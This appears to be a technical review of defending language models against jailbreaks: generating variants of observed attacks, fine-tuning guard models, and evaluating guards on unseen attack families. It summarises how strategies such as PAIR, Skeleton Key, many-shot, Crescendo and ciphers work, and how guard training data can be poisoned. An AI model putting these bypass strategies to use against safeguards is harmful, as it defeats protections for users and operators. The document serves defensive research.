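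Diversity is hard to measure. The usual method is to check that the variants' embeddings are far apart, but *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that embeddings mostly reflect the request rather than the strategy. The paper compared jailbreaks for 50 harmful requests, using two lists of strategies and two embedding models. In one of the four combinations, pairs of jailbreaks with the same request and strategy had an average similarity of 0.72. The average fell only to 0.65 with a different strategy, but to 0.35 with a different request. The other three combinations showed the same pattern.

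A thousand variants on a hundred requests will therefore look diverse even if the proliferation model has pasted every request into the same template. Song and colleagues avoid this by removing the part of the embedding that identifies the request. If vᵢ is what remains for variant i, scaled to length 1, its novelty is

1 − max cos(vᵢ, vⱼ),

where the maximum runs over all the other variants j in the group. A variant with a near-copy in the group scores close to 0, even if the copy asks for something else. Song and colleagues use the score to train an attack generator, but a defender could apply the same measure to finished data.

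Deleting near-copies doesn't make a generator produce more new ideas. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), which didn't study jailbreaks, adding a duplicate filter to one generator lowered its diversity score from 23.8% to 18.3%, because the filter rejected repeats without steering the model towards anything new. Changing the instructions during generation produced new material but let some duplicates through. Only combining the two methods kept the output diverse and free of near-copies. The filter alone may be enough when a few hundred distinct ideas will do, which could be true of a narrow family of jailbreaks.

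Defenders also need to check for copies of training prompts in the test data. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that 1,711 of the 2,147 long cyberattack prompts in their test set matched shorter prompts in their training data, which left 436 for a clean test. Proliferation makes such overlap likely, because variants of one observed jailbreak can end up in both sets.

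### What later generators add

Simple imitation leaves the proliferation model to infer which features belong to the strategy. Ming and colleagues make those features explicit by having a model derive a set of rewriting rules from the 30 or more examples. For classical Chinese, the rules cover register, figurative language, framing and surface ornament. The generator then applies combinations of these rules to plain requests from a pool of more than 100,000 that Sangfor's staff have already labelled, about half as harmful and half as harmless. Each new sample keeps the label of its original request.

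The method makes gaps in the data easier to find. Every batch must cover all ten harm categories in the pool, so the guard doesn't learn to associate the technique with one topic. But the framing rule can obscure the harmful intent if the generator overuses it, so Ming and colleagues apply it only to some samples.

They also put harmless requests through the same rewriting. Most of these are ordinary, but 20% to 30% are borderline. In the bookshop example, the guard would be trained on requests for page counts written as catalogue cards and labelled harmless, as well as requests for endings written the same way. Peng and colleagues' guard was trained on harmless examples only as ordinary questions, so the form of an attack was itself a clue to the label.

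Qi and colleagues trained their guard with and without disguised harmless prompts. Without them, it allowed 59.0% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 80.0%, and 81.5% of everyday reasoning questions, down from 98.8%. It also caught more harmful prompts, but at least part of that gain probably came from blocking more prompts of every kind.

Ming and colleagues then choose which samples to keep according to the errors of the guard now in use. They run the guard eight times on each sample and call the sample hard if the guard is ever wrong or if its average confidence is 0.8 or less. All the hard samples stay. If a label has H hard samples and E easy ones, the number kept is

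H + min(ρH, E),

where ρ is 0.5 for the label that the guard handles better and 0.25 for the other. Take a guard that blocks too much and finds 1,000 harmless and 400 harmful samples hard. With enough easy samples to draw on, the training set would contain 1,250 harmless and 600 harmful ones. The extra easy samples limit the imbalance and preserve what the guard already does well.

For a role-play jailbreak, this selection cut the batch from 4,000 samples to 2,235. The F1 score, which falls when a guard misses attacks or blocks harmless text, was 98.44 with the selected samples and 98.46 with all of them. Swapping the two values of ρ lowered the score to 97.26. On a new category of harm, gambling advice, selection raised the score from 97.32 to 98.61. For jailbreaks, the main benefit of selection seems to be a smaller training set. That matters at Sangfor because each update retrains the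 guard on everything kept from earlier updates.

Qi and colleagues' generator relies less on imitation. It collects strategies from public sources, combines and alters them, and revises those that fail. It discards candidates too similar to an existing strategy, using an embedding similarity cut-off of 0.80, and admits the rest only if they succeed on at least 80% of a fixed set of requests to a small open model. The pool grew from 50 strategies to 200. To disguise a prompt, the generator applies up to three strategies in a row, choosing each next one based on what has worked before. With 200 strategies, there are about eight million (200³) possible sequences of three.

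When the generator trains the guard, it makes up to 20 attempts to disguise each prompt and stops as soon as the guard misclassifies one. If the guard classifies all 20 correctly, the last attempt goes into the training data. Imitation doesn't use this feedback, so most of its 1,000 attempts may be variants that the guard already blocks.

The evolved strategies are much stronger attacks. Within 60 tries per request, the generator succeeded on 78.2% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 25.2% for 200 strategies found in public sources and applied at random. Part of that difference comes from the generator's learned selection of strategies. But it still reached 65.0% without that selection, so better strategies probably explain most of the difference.

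The guard benefited less. It caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine test sets when trained against the evolving generator, compared with 92.5% when trained against a generator with a fixed pool of 200 strategies.

Much of what this generator does is automated red-teaming by Peng and colleagues' definition, because a mixture of three strategies no longer belongs to the family of any one observed jailbreak. Imitation or explicit rewriting rules are more direct tools for a defender who needs to block a specific new jailbreak today, while evolution is better suited to preparing for attacks that nobody has reported yet. Unlike Peng and colleagues' procedure, neither of the two later systems generates the long conversations in which some jailbreaks work, because Ming and colleagues handle only single requests and single exchanges, and Qi and colleagues train their guard on individual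 prompts.

### Handling the data safely

A finished set of variants is a collection of jailbreaks, some of which work. Multi-turn variants carry a further risk because the proliferation model also writes the assistant's replies. In one variant printed by Peng and colleagues, the replies discuss how improvised weapons work. The generated data can therefore contain harmful information even if nobody has sent a variant to the target model. If the guard reads only the user's messages, the defender can delete the replies before storing the data.

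Researchers differ in how much they release. Peng and colleagues published all the attacks in their benchmark, along with the code. Qi and colleagues published their attack generator, its full pool of strategies and the guard. Ming and colleagues released test sets but sanitised the examples that illustrate their rewriting rules. A working generator is riskier to publish than a fixed list of variants, because attackers can use it to look for new variants after a developer has blocked the old ones. Defenders could share the generator only with vetted researchers, as with the sensitive details in a catalogue, and publish the guard and the test scores.

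Seeds and harmless examples often come from real users, whose messages may contain personal details. Kramár and colleagues removed such details from the user traffic they used. An attacker might also submit ordinary text disguised as a new jailbreak, so that the defender generates a thousand copies of it and trains the guard to block harmless users. At Sangfor, a person must confirm each new threat before generation begins. Ming and colleagues keep this step, although it slows the system, because it makes the training data harder to poison.

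## Fitting a defence to the variants

Peng and colleagues compared five ways to build a defence from a set of variants, using their benchmark, RapidResponseBench. Fine-tuning the guard on the variants worked best. With one observed example of each attack strategy, it cut the attack success rate (ASR) by an average of 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and 93.6% on modified ones.

### The benchmark

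RapidResponseBench simulates a company whose model is already in use. A guard checks each prompt before it reaches the model. The company can identify a harmful answer only after the user has received it, perhaps because the model streams its answers word by word or because people review them. The company then has to adapt its defence using the few successful jailbreaks it has found.

The attacks follow six published strategies. Each has a modified version, which stands for an attacker's attempt to get round an updated defence.

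| Strategy | Principle | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request until the target complies | Distorted spelling and translated words |
| ReNeLLM | Hide the request in a routine task, such as completing a table or a program | A different routine task |
| Skeleton Key | Persuade the model to give warnings instead of refusals | A further instruction that conflicts with refusing |
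| Many-shot jailbreaking | Fill the prompt with examples of a model complying | More examples |
| Crescendo | Lead the conversation towards the request in small steps | Encoded user messages |
| Cipher | Write the request in code | A different code |

Peng and colleagues tested these attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3 and a 7-billion-weight model from the French company Mistral. They protected each with Llama Guard 2, an openly available 8-billion-weight guard from Meta, which they set up to check only the user's input. The plain many-shot attack never got past the guard, which detected the harmful examples in the prompt. The researchers needed an attack that did, so they added text addressed to the guard itself. This worked because the guard is a language model and tends to follow instructions. Even the strengthened attack never succeeded on GPT-4o, so they left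 it out of the tests on that model.

The harmful requests come from AdvBench, a public list. The researchers randomly drew three sets of 100 requests: one for the attacks the defender may observe, one for the in-distribution test and one for the out-of-distribution test. The sets don't overlap, so a defence gains nothing by memorising the requests in the observed attacks. A version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights judges the answers. The harmless requests come from WildChat, the collection of real questions to ChatGPT.

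### Four defences that leave the guard's weights alone

The simplest defence uses regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. In the bookshop example, a pattern might look for the words "catalogue card" followed within 200 characters by "ending". Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, writes a pattern for each observed jailbreak and each variant. A program checks that the pattern runs, matches the jailbreak and matches none of a fixed set of harmless prompts. If a check fails, Claude receives a description of the failure and tries again, up to a total of five attempts. The filter blocks every prompt that matches at least one pattern.

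A filter like this can contain thousands of patterns, and their mistakes add up. Suppose that there are 6,000 patterns and that each wrongly matches one harmless prompt in 100,000. If the mistakes were independent, the filter would block

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^6,000 ≈ 5.8%

of harmless prompts. The real figure would be lower, since patterns for the same strategy overlap. But an error that rare in a single pattern is hard to catch in advance, even with several thousand harmless prompts to check against.

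The embedding defence fits a logistic regression to the prompts' embeddings. For a prompt with embedding x, the classifier estimates the probability of a jailbreak as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b))),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. Peng and colleagues fitted it on 6,000 harmless prompts and a similar number of jailbreaks and variants, and counted each harmless prompt five times as heavily, which discourages false alarms. The classifier is tiny and quick to train. Its weakness is that it can only draw one flat boundary through the space of embeddings. Since embeddings reflect a jailbreak's request more than its strategy, as Song and colleagues found, that boundary may separate topics better than it separates disguises.

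The few-shot defence adds examples to the guard's input alongside the new prompt. The examples are the five stored jailbreaks or variants whose embeddings are most similar to the new prompt's. This requires no training, so the defence can start as soon as the variants exist. But Llama Guard 2 accepts only 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), so five long conversations may not fit.

The last of the four, called a defence prompt, adds a short reminder of the model's principles to the end of the user's prompt and relies on the model to refuse, rather than blocking anything itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a reminder for each jailbreak and variant, tests it on the model with both the jailbreak and a harmless prompt, and revises it for up to five rounds until the model resists the jailbreak and still answers the harmless prompt. When a new prompt arrives, the system looks for similar jailbreaks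 in its store and applies their reminder. The defence's effectiveness is limited by the model's own safety training.

### Fine-tuning the guard

The fifth defence retrains the guard itself. Peng and colleagues combined the observed jailbreaks and their variants with an equal number of WildChat questions, so the guard couldn't do well by favouring one label. The training set had about 12,000 prompts for the two open models and about 10,000 for GPT-4o, for which there were no many-shot attacks.

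They didn't retrain all 8 billion weights. They used low-rank adaptation, which freezes each weight matrix W that it adapts and adds a small correction:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA.

B has only r columns and A has only r rows, and training changes only these two matrices. Peng and colleagues set r to 8 and α to 32, so the product BA is multiplied by four. For a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B and A together contain 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many as the 16.8 million in W. Training so few weights saves memory and probably also helps the guard retain most of what it had learned before.

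Training the guard used each prompt once, in batches of 32, for about 375 updates on the larger training set. This short training run fits the aim of responding soon after a jailbreak appears.

A guard scores each prompt for how likely it is to be unsafe and blocks it if the score reaches a threshold. Fine-tuning shifts all the scores, so the old threshold is no longer equally strict. The researchers therefore set a new threshold at which the system refused the same share of harmless training prompts as before. For example, if the original guard had blocked 60 of 6,000 harmless prompts, the new threshold would block the 60 that now scored highest. Without this step, a guard could lower its ASR just by blocking more prompts of every kind.

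### Results with one example of each strategy

After one example of each strategy, the regular expressions had cut the attack success rate on new attacks of the same kind more than 15-fold, and the fine-tuned guard had cut it more than 240-fold. The other three defences needed more examples to achieve similar reductions.

Every defence also reduced the ASR on modified attacks, but the regular expressions and the embedding classifier lost much more of their effect than the two defences that use the guard. The defence prompt sometimes did better on modified attacks than on the originals. The fine-tuned guard had the lowest ASR in both tests. All five defences raised the refusal rate on WildChat by amounts that Peng and colleagues consider acceptable, and the fine-tuned guard raised it very little.

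The regular expressions did well in the first test because new attacks of the same kind share much of their text with the old ones. If a customer asks for the endings of fifty novels on library catalogue cards, a pattern that matches the card's standard phrases will catch all fifty, even if the titles are new. A publisher's data sheet in French uses the same strategy but contains none of those phrases, so the pattern misses it. Similarly, a pattern that matches long runs of numbers catches any message in a numerical code but misses one in Morse.

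Simple methods often do well on in-distribution tests, where the test prompts come from the same data as the training prompts. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) compared guards and found that a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, was competitive on such a test even though it was given only the individual words in each prompt. A defence can therefore earn a high in-distribution score by recognising vocabulary, and that score alone doesn't show whether the defence has learned anything about the jailbreak strategy.

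Fine-tuning has an advantage over writing regular expressions because it starts with a model that can already read several languages and recognise many harmful requests. The model only has to learn from the variants that the kinds of request it already recognises can be disguised in new ways, whereas each regular expression has to be written from scratch. That would explain why the fine-tuned guard held up better on modified attacks, though the benchmark doesn't test this explanation.

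Fine-tuning the guard left 0.4% of the original ASR on attacks of the same kind and 6.4% on modified ones. The second figure is 16 times the first, so an attacker whose old jailbreak has stopped working still has a good reason to modify it.

The 240-fold figure is also imprecise because it is based on very few successes. With one attack per request, six strategies and three models give 1,800 attacks in each test, or 1,700 without the many-shot attacks on GPT-4o. Even if all 1,700 had worked on the original system, only about seven (0.4%) would have worked on the defended one. Two or three more successes would have lowered the factor considerably, so the result is better read as evidence that almost no attacks got through than as a measured ratio. The 15-fold figure for modified attacks is based on more successes, so a few extra would change it less.

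### How much the variants contribute

These results don't show whether the variants were necessary, since the fine-tuned guard might have done nearly as well with the observed jailbreaks alone. Peng and colleagues tested this by giving each defence one observed jailbreak per strategy and between zero and 1,000 attempts at generating variants. They measured the average ASR over the two tests combined. When there were fewer variants, they repeated them to fill the training set, so that the guard trained for the same length of time in each case.

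The attack success rate against the fine-tuned guard fell from 12% with no variants in its training data to about 1.3% with the most variants. The amount of training was the same, so the improvement must have come from the variety of the examples.

The headline results allow a rough estimate of the original ASR. If modified and unmodified attacks were equally successful against the original system, fine-tuning with variants left an average of (0.4% + 6.4%) / 2 = 3.4% of the original ASR. The remaining ASR was 1.3%, so the original would have been about 38%. On this estimate, training on repeated copies of one jailbreak per strategy removed about two-thirds of the successes, and adding variants removed nine-tenths of the rest. A defender who has no time to generate variants should still train on the example they have.

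The other defences gained less from more variants, which roughly halved the ASR for the regular expressions and the embedding classifier and made little difference to the defence prompt. With no variants, though, the defence prompt had a lower ASR than either the regular expressions or the fine-tuned guard. It may be useful as a stopgap in the first hours after discovering a jailbreak, before the variants are ready.

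Peng and colleagues also tested proliferation models ranging from 8 billion to 405 billion weights. The fine-tuned guard's ASR was about 40% lower with the strongest model than with the weakest, although the ASR didn't fall at every step. They describe the gains from a more capable model as "only modest" in the introduction, but conclude in their analysis that fine-tuning benefits "substantially" from one.

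Both descriptions are defensible. A 40% cut is large in relative terms, but the attack success rate (ASR) was already so low that the cut probably amounts to less than one percentage point. Going from no variants to the full number lowered the ASR by more than ten percentage points. A stronger proliferation model barely helped the other defences.

The trend may be uneven because the researchers ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Peng and colleagues point out that MMLU doesn't measure how diverse a model's variants are, how closely the model resembles the one that wrote the original attacks, or how readily it agrees to write jailbreaks. A defender with a limited budget should probably generate more variants with an adequate model before paying for a better one.

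### What the benchmark leaves uncertain

The researchers chose the modifications themselves, and some are much milder than others. The modified many-shot attack only adds more examples. When a prompt is too long for Llama Guard 2, the system cuts out the middle, so if the original attack already exceeded the limit, the guard may have received almost the same text in both versions. The modified Crescendo and Cipher attacks can change nearly every character of the guard's input. The average reduction of 93.6% includes both mild and extensive modifications, so a defender who expects mostly encoded attacks shouldn't count on it.

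Peng and colleagues did not search for the modification that would work best against a particular defence, and they acknowledge that attackers who know how the response works may be able to design attacks around it. Their test shows how well a defence handles one plausible change per strategy, which is easier than handling an attacker who keeps trying.

Piet and colleagues studied how jailbreaks changed over time, without choosing the changes themselves. They sorted 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023 by date, trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When they retrained it every week, the miss rate stayed low.

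This suggests that jailbreaks in circulation change gradually, and that a detector doesn't have to anticipate every change if someone keeps updating it. But the detector's task was easier than that of the benchmark's guards. The collection contains only single-message jailbreaks written by people, most of them meant for general use and copied from one another. Piet and colleagues also assumed that the attackers weren't trying to avoid the detector. The gradual change is therefore a better guide to ordinary misuse than to what a determined attacker might do, which is closer to the benchmark's modifications.

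RapidResponseBench also gives the defender an example of each of its six attack strategies before testing begins, and the defence adapts to all of them together. The results therefore don't show how well the fitted guard would block a seventh strategy, or how well it would still block the first six after adapting to the seventh.

The refusal figures have a different problem. The researchers took the harmless training prompts from WildChat, set the threshold on those same prompts, and measured refusals on WildChat too. Llama Guard 2 had probably not been trained on this kind of data before, as Peng and colleagues note, so fine-tuning also taught it what ordinary questions to ChatGPT look like. This would have lowered refusals on WildChat. It would also have lowered the ASR indirectly, because lower scores on harmless prompts allow a lower threshold, which stops more attacks for the same number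 of refusals.

The benefit might not carry over to a system with different users. A bank's chatbot receives questions about mortgages and lost cards, and a programming assistant receives thousands of lines of code. A threshold that suits ChatGPT's users may block too many of these. Defenders should set the threshold using their own traffic, preferably prompts that the guard hasn't trained on. A guard tends to give familiar harmless prompts lower scores than new ones, so a threshold based on its training data will be slightly too strict in use. This may partly explain why refusals rose a little even for a guard calibrated to keep them level.

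Finally, the models are old. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and the Mistral model all date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Meta has replaced Llama Guard 2 with versions 3 and 4, but *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which introduces a small guard and compares 15 others, ranks both below an 8-billion-weight guard from Nvidia. The benchmark's absolute success rates are therefore out of date. Its comparisons between defences are more likely to hold, but only a test on newer systems can confirm them.

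### Later tests

No published study appears to repeat the whole benchmark with newer models. *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It tested four of the five defences, all but the fine-tuned guard, against different attacks on a different model, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus.

They started with jailbreaks from the internet and from human testers, then used GPT-4 and eight published attack methods to transform them, for example by translating them, encoding them or turning them into code. Their refusal test was much harder than WildChat because it used harmless requests that sound dangerous, along with ordinary requests disguised in the same ways as the attacks.

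| Defence | ASR, original jailbreaks | ASR, transformed jailbreaks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 46% | 65% | 8.7% |
| Embedding classifier | 36% | 45% | 12.3% |
| Examples shown to the guard | 71% | 80% | 1.9% |
| Defence prompt | 10% | 61% | 19.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, unmodified | 55% | 42% | 8.3% |
| Xiang and colleagues' own defence | 6% | 6% | 2.2% |

All four defences from RapidResponseBench did worse on the transformed jailbreaks, and none stopped more than about half of them. Their ranking also changed. The defence prompt, which had sometimes done better on modified attacks in the original study, declined most. The few-shot defence let through more attacks than an unmodified Llama Guard 3. It refused hardly any harmless requests, but that doesn't make up for an ASR of 80%.

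These figures don't refute the original results. Many of the attacks in Xiang and colleagues' transformed set, "Jailbreak Proliferation", are not variants in the sense used here, because adding a cipher to a role-play introduces a second strategy. The set mostly tests how well the defences handle unfamiliar strategies. The fit to the original jailbreaks was also incomplete. Any successful regular expression matches the jailbreak it was written for, so an ASR of 46% on the originals means that many of them had no working pattern of their own. Finally, the researchers compared older defences with one they had designed themselves and may have tuned more carefully.

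Still, four of the five defences look fragile outside the conditions in which they were first tested, so their good results in the 2024 benchmark don't guarantee that they will stop a family of jailbreaks.

Stored examples may also be more useful if the system searches them by strategy, as in the defence that Xiang and colleagues designed. A language model briefly describes the strategy of each known jailbreak, and the system stores an embedding of the description. When a new prompt arrives, the model describes the prompt's strategy too, and the system retrieves up to five similar descriptions with their jailbreaks. The model uses these to decide whether the user's real request is harmful. The few-shot defence is similar, but its search compares whole prompts.

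When the researchers compared whole prompts instead, the ASR rose from 5.7% to 21.6% and the share of harmless requests refused rose from 2.2% to 22.1%. This would be expected if ordinary embeddings mainly record what a prompt asks for. But the method needs a capable model. With an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in place of Qwen-Plus, the ASR was 25.9% and the refusal rate 17.2%. The method also requires several extra steps for every prompt, including those from harmless users.

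The evidence for the fine-tuned guard comes from studies with other aims. Yang, Fu and colleagues (*AdaptiveGuard*, 2025) tested an 8-billion-weight Llama Guard on 100 plain harmful requests and on the same requests disguised with three attack methods. It blocked 72% of the plain requests, but only 50%, 20% or 12% of the disguised ones, depending on the attack method. They then updated the guard repeatedly by low-rank adaptation as new kinds of attack arrived. It took a median of four updates to reach its best performance on a new attack, and 44 in the slowest case.

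A much smaller guard, with 137 million weights, needed a median of two updates. After all the updates, its F1 score on ordinary prompts was 85%, compared with 80% for the Llama Guard. So a defender may not need a large guard to adapt quickly. Yang and colleagues trained on attacks that the system had flagged, without generating variants, so their results support fine-tuning as a way to adapt a guard but don't show what proliferation adds.

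Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later version of the complete procedure in *Rapid Poison*. They used the newer Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion weights, and generated the variants with Google's Gemini models. The training set held 3,000 variants from three of the six strategies (PAIR, Crescendo and Cipher) and 3,000 WildChat questions. They trained the guard until it classified at least 90% of held-out examples correctly for each strategy.

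The fitted guard wrongly flagged between 0.8% and 3.2% of harmless requests, depending on the test set. Two of the four test sets came from WildChat. Of the other two, one contained real conversations with other chatbots, and one contained harmless questions that sound dangerous. The results on these two sets make it less likely that low refusals depend on testing with the same kind of data as in training, at least for general conversation. At 3.2%, a large service would still refuse about one harmless request in 31. As in the original benchmark, none of the test sets consisted of harmless requests disguised as jailbreaks.

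Huang and colleagues mainly studied sabotage, and found that attackers who can slip doctored jailbreaks into the observed examples can corrupt the guard a defender fits to them. Their runs without doctored examples show that the procedure still works with a newer guard and newer proliferation models. But they had 300 observed jailbreaks for each strategy and generated only about three variants from each, whereas Peng and colleagues made 1,000 attempts from a single jailbreak. The Sangfor guard described by Ming and colleagues starts from at least 30 examples of each threat. The claim that one example can be enough therefore still rests mainly on the 2024 experiment by Peng and colleagues.

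## Testing a defence on variants it has not seen

A guard that has adapted to a jailbreak may have learned the jailbreak's strategy, or only some feature that the training examples happened to share. To find out which, testers need prompts that differ from the training data in a known way. RapidResponseBench changed the requests in one test and modified the attacks in the other, but every attack followed a strategy that the guard had trained on. Tests are usually harder when they use whole families of attacks that were absent from the guard's training data, or attacks that appeared after its developers finished building it.

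### Four tests

| Test | In the bookshop | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| New requests under a known attack | The library catalogue card, for novels absent from the training data | The guard recognises this attack whatever the request |
| Modified variants | The same disguise as a publisher's data sheet in French | The guard withstands the kinds of change that the testers made |
| Held-out families | Small steps over a long chat, when the guard trained only on forms | The guard recognises some strategies it has never met |
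| Later attacks | Whatever customers invent after the filter goes live | The guard lasted for the period of the test |

Testing a defence on new requests requires separate lists of requests for training and testing, as in RapidResponseBench. A test on modified attacks is only as hard as the modifications, so a result such as "blocks 94% of modified attacks" means little unless the testers describe what they changed.

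A family counts as held out only if nobody used any member of it to train the guard, choose its settings or set its threshold. The defender should set whole families aside before generating variants from the rest, so that variants of one observed jailbreak don't end up in both the training data and the test. With ten families, the defender can build the guard ten times, leaving out a different family each time. The ten scores describe the method of building the guard and only approximately describe the guard that goes into use, which will normally have been trained on all ten families.

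For the fourth test, developers freeze the guard on a chosen date and collect attacks that appear afterwards, preferably with harmless traffic from the same months. Ming and colleagues have such data from Sangfor, where six threats surfaced while the guard was in use. They point out that the usual benchmarks stay fixed as new jailbreaks appear, so a guard can do well on them and still fail on recent threats. They released nine test sets covering the six threats. Because these sets are now public, a good score on them doesn't show that a guard trained after the release can handle later attacks.

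Which unseen jailbreaks are hardest to detect varies. The jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues collected changed so gradually that an unchanged detector missed only 5.5% of them after nine months. The researchers also tested two families of machine-written attacks that were not in their collection. Even a detector retrained every week caught only 10% of the successful attacks from one family and 14% from the other.

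### How a random split inflates a score

Suppose a guard blocks 99% of variants from families in its training data and 40% of variants from new families. One tester shuffles all the available variants and sets a fifth aside. Nearly every family in the test set then has members in the training set too, and the tester reports 99%. Another tester holds out whole families and reports 40%. If one attack in five in real traffic comes from a new family, the guard will block

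0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 40% = 87.2%.

The estimate from the random split is that 1% of attacks get through, but the real share is 12.8%, and new families account for 12 percentage points of that. Blocking every attack from known families would therefore raise the share of attacks blocked in use by less than one percentage point. If attackers noticed what worked and half of all attacks came from new families, the guard would block only 69.5% of attacks.

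The random split fails here because it leaks information about the test data into the training data. It tends to put at least one member of every family into the training set, and one member may be enough to identify many of its relatives. Malware also comes in families of closely related variants, and malware researchers ran into this problem years before there were jailbreaks. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) re-examined two well-known Android malware detectors on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malicious. Under ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data at random into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine, the detectors had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. Trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, the same detectors scored 0.58 and 0.32.

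Pendlebury and colleagues also warn against taking harmless and malicious examples from different periods, because a classifier can then learn to tell the periods apart. When the examples were mismatched in this way, the two detectors scored 0.77 and 0.65, even though the malicious test apps were newer than the malicious training apps. Jailbreak data has a similar weakness when the harmless prompts come from real users and the attacks come from a proliferation model, because the guard may learn to recognise the model's prose.

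An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), adds that malware classifiers may not perform consistently over time even when developers retrain them.

### Guards on unfamiliar data

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested how far classifiers depend on the source of their data. The benchmark combined 18 datasets, about 105,000 prompts in all, including jailbreaks, prompt injections, plain harmful requests and ordinary text. Fomin trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation, but 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing. With three other language models, the AUC gap between the two methods ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

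Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so a classifier that recognises which dataset a prompt came from can often label it correctly from that alone. A second classifier, trained to identify the source dataset, was right 96.6% of the time. But accuracy also falls on unseen datasets that mix attacks with harmless prompts. When the classifier was trained without the dataset it was tested on, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one mixed dataset and only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and the best raised average accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

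The 0.912 may be slightly too low because it pools scores from separately trained classifiers, and a score of 0.7 from one may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. Pooling can't explain the drops in accuracy on single datasets, though.

Leaving out a dataset isn't the same as leaving out a family, because one dataset can contain many families and one family can appear in several datasets. A new dataset also brings a different style and different harmless prompts, so a drop in the score doesn't show which change caused it. Fomin notes that if two datasets were built the same way, leaving out one of them is too easy a test. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a stricter evaluation, Gate AI, that removes duplicates across datasets before leaving any out.

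Other comparisons of old and new data are harder to interpret. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten openly available guards on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate guard on the public prompts, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on those to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suspects that the guards had trained on public benchmarks, but says the data can't prove it. The new prompts were also harder, because most placed a harmful request in a plausible professional setting.

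The mix of prompts also changed, with about 500 harmless prompts in the public set and only ten in the new one. A guard that lets almost everything through therefore has lower accuracy on the new set even if it is no worse at detecting harmful prompts. The accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but its detection rate, calculated from Young's totals, barely changed. It caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard's detection rate fell from about 90% to between 29% and 36%.

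*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop. A detector from the company ProtectAI had an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data, and 0.000 on 200 prompts from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. *GuardNet* attributes this to a complete failure to generalise, but the detector was probably facing a task it wasn't built for. It is meant to find prompt injections, and the 200 prompts are plain requests, some harmful and some harmless. When Fomin ran what appears to be the same detector on the 18 datasets, it caught none of the plain harmful requests there either.

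Holding out families doesn't always lower the score. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector for attacks that try to extract a model's hidden instructions. When each of four attack families was held out in turn, the detector caught an average of 99.98% of the attacks and flagged no harmless prompts. Attacks in all four families have the same goal, so they may have more in common than jailbreaks that seek anything from malware to forged documents. Each test had only about 1,000 harmless prompts, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (with no false alarms in n prompts, the upper limit is about 3/n).

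Developers who find leaked examples can remove them and score the guard again, but the new score is hard to interpret. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports that removing a contaminated category lowered the guard's detection rate on one set of attacks from 80.6% to 78.4%. The guard had detected 99.6% of the prompts in that category, so removing them would have lowered the average whether the guard had memorised them or they were just easy to detect.

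Many papers test defences on a fixed list of published attack families. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that scales down part of a model's internal computation when the model's attention becomes unusually diffuse during an answer. It compares this defence with seven others on seven published families, under identical conditions. On an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, the share of attacks blocked rose from 38.1% to 97.0%. The defence isn't trained on jailbreaks, so in one sense every family was new to it.

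A fixed list like this makes comparisons fair and easy to repeat, but it becomes less useful over time because developers of new models can train against the published attacks. The newer Qwen3.5-9B already blocked 94.6% of the attacks on the list without any added defence, which left little room to measure the defence's effect. Adding the defence raised the rate by one percentage point. Dang and colleagues leave multi-turn attacks and attackers who adapt to the defence for later work. According to Fomin, adaptive attackers have broken many defences that scored well on fixed sets, including twelve that Nasr and colleagues bypassed in 2025.

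### Why variants are not independent evidence

A proliferation model can write a test set of any size in an afternoon, but more variants don't necessarily make the result more certain. If a guard recognises or misses one catalogue card in the bookshop, it will probably do the same with most of the next 99, so the hundred results provide little more evidence than one.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If a test set has families of m variants each, and r is the correlation between results in the same family, the design effect is

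1 + (m − 1)r.

Dividing the number of variants by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative. For 1,000 variants in ten families of 100, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the variants count as about 20 independent prompts.

Suppose the guard blocks 40% of the 1,000 variants. If the variants were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 3 percentage points either way. With 20 effective prompts, it is about 22 points, so the true block rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 62%.

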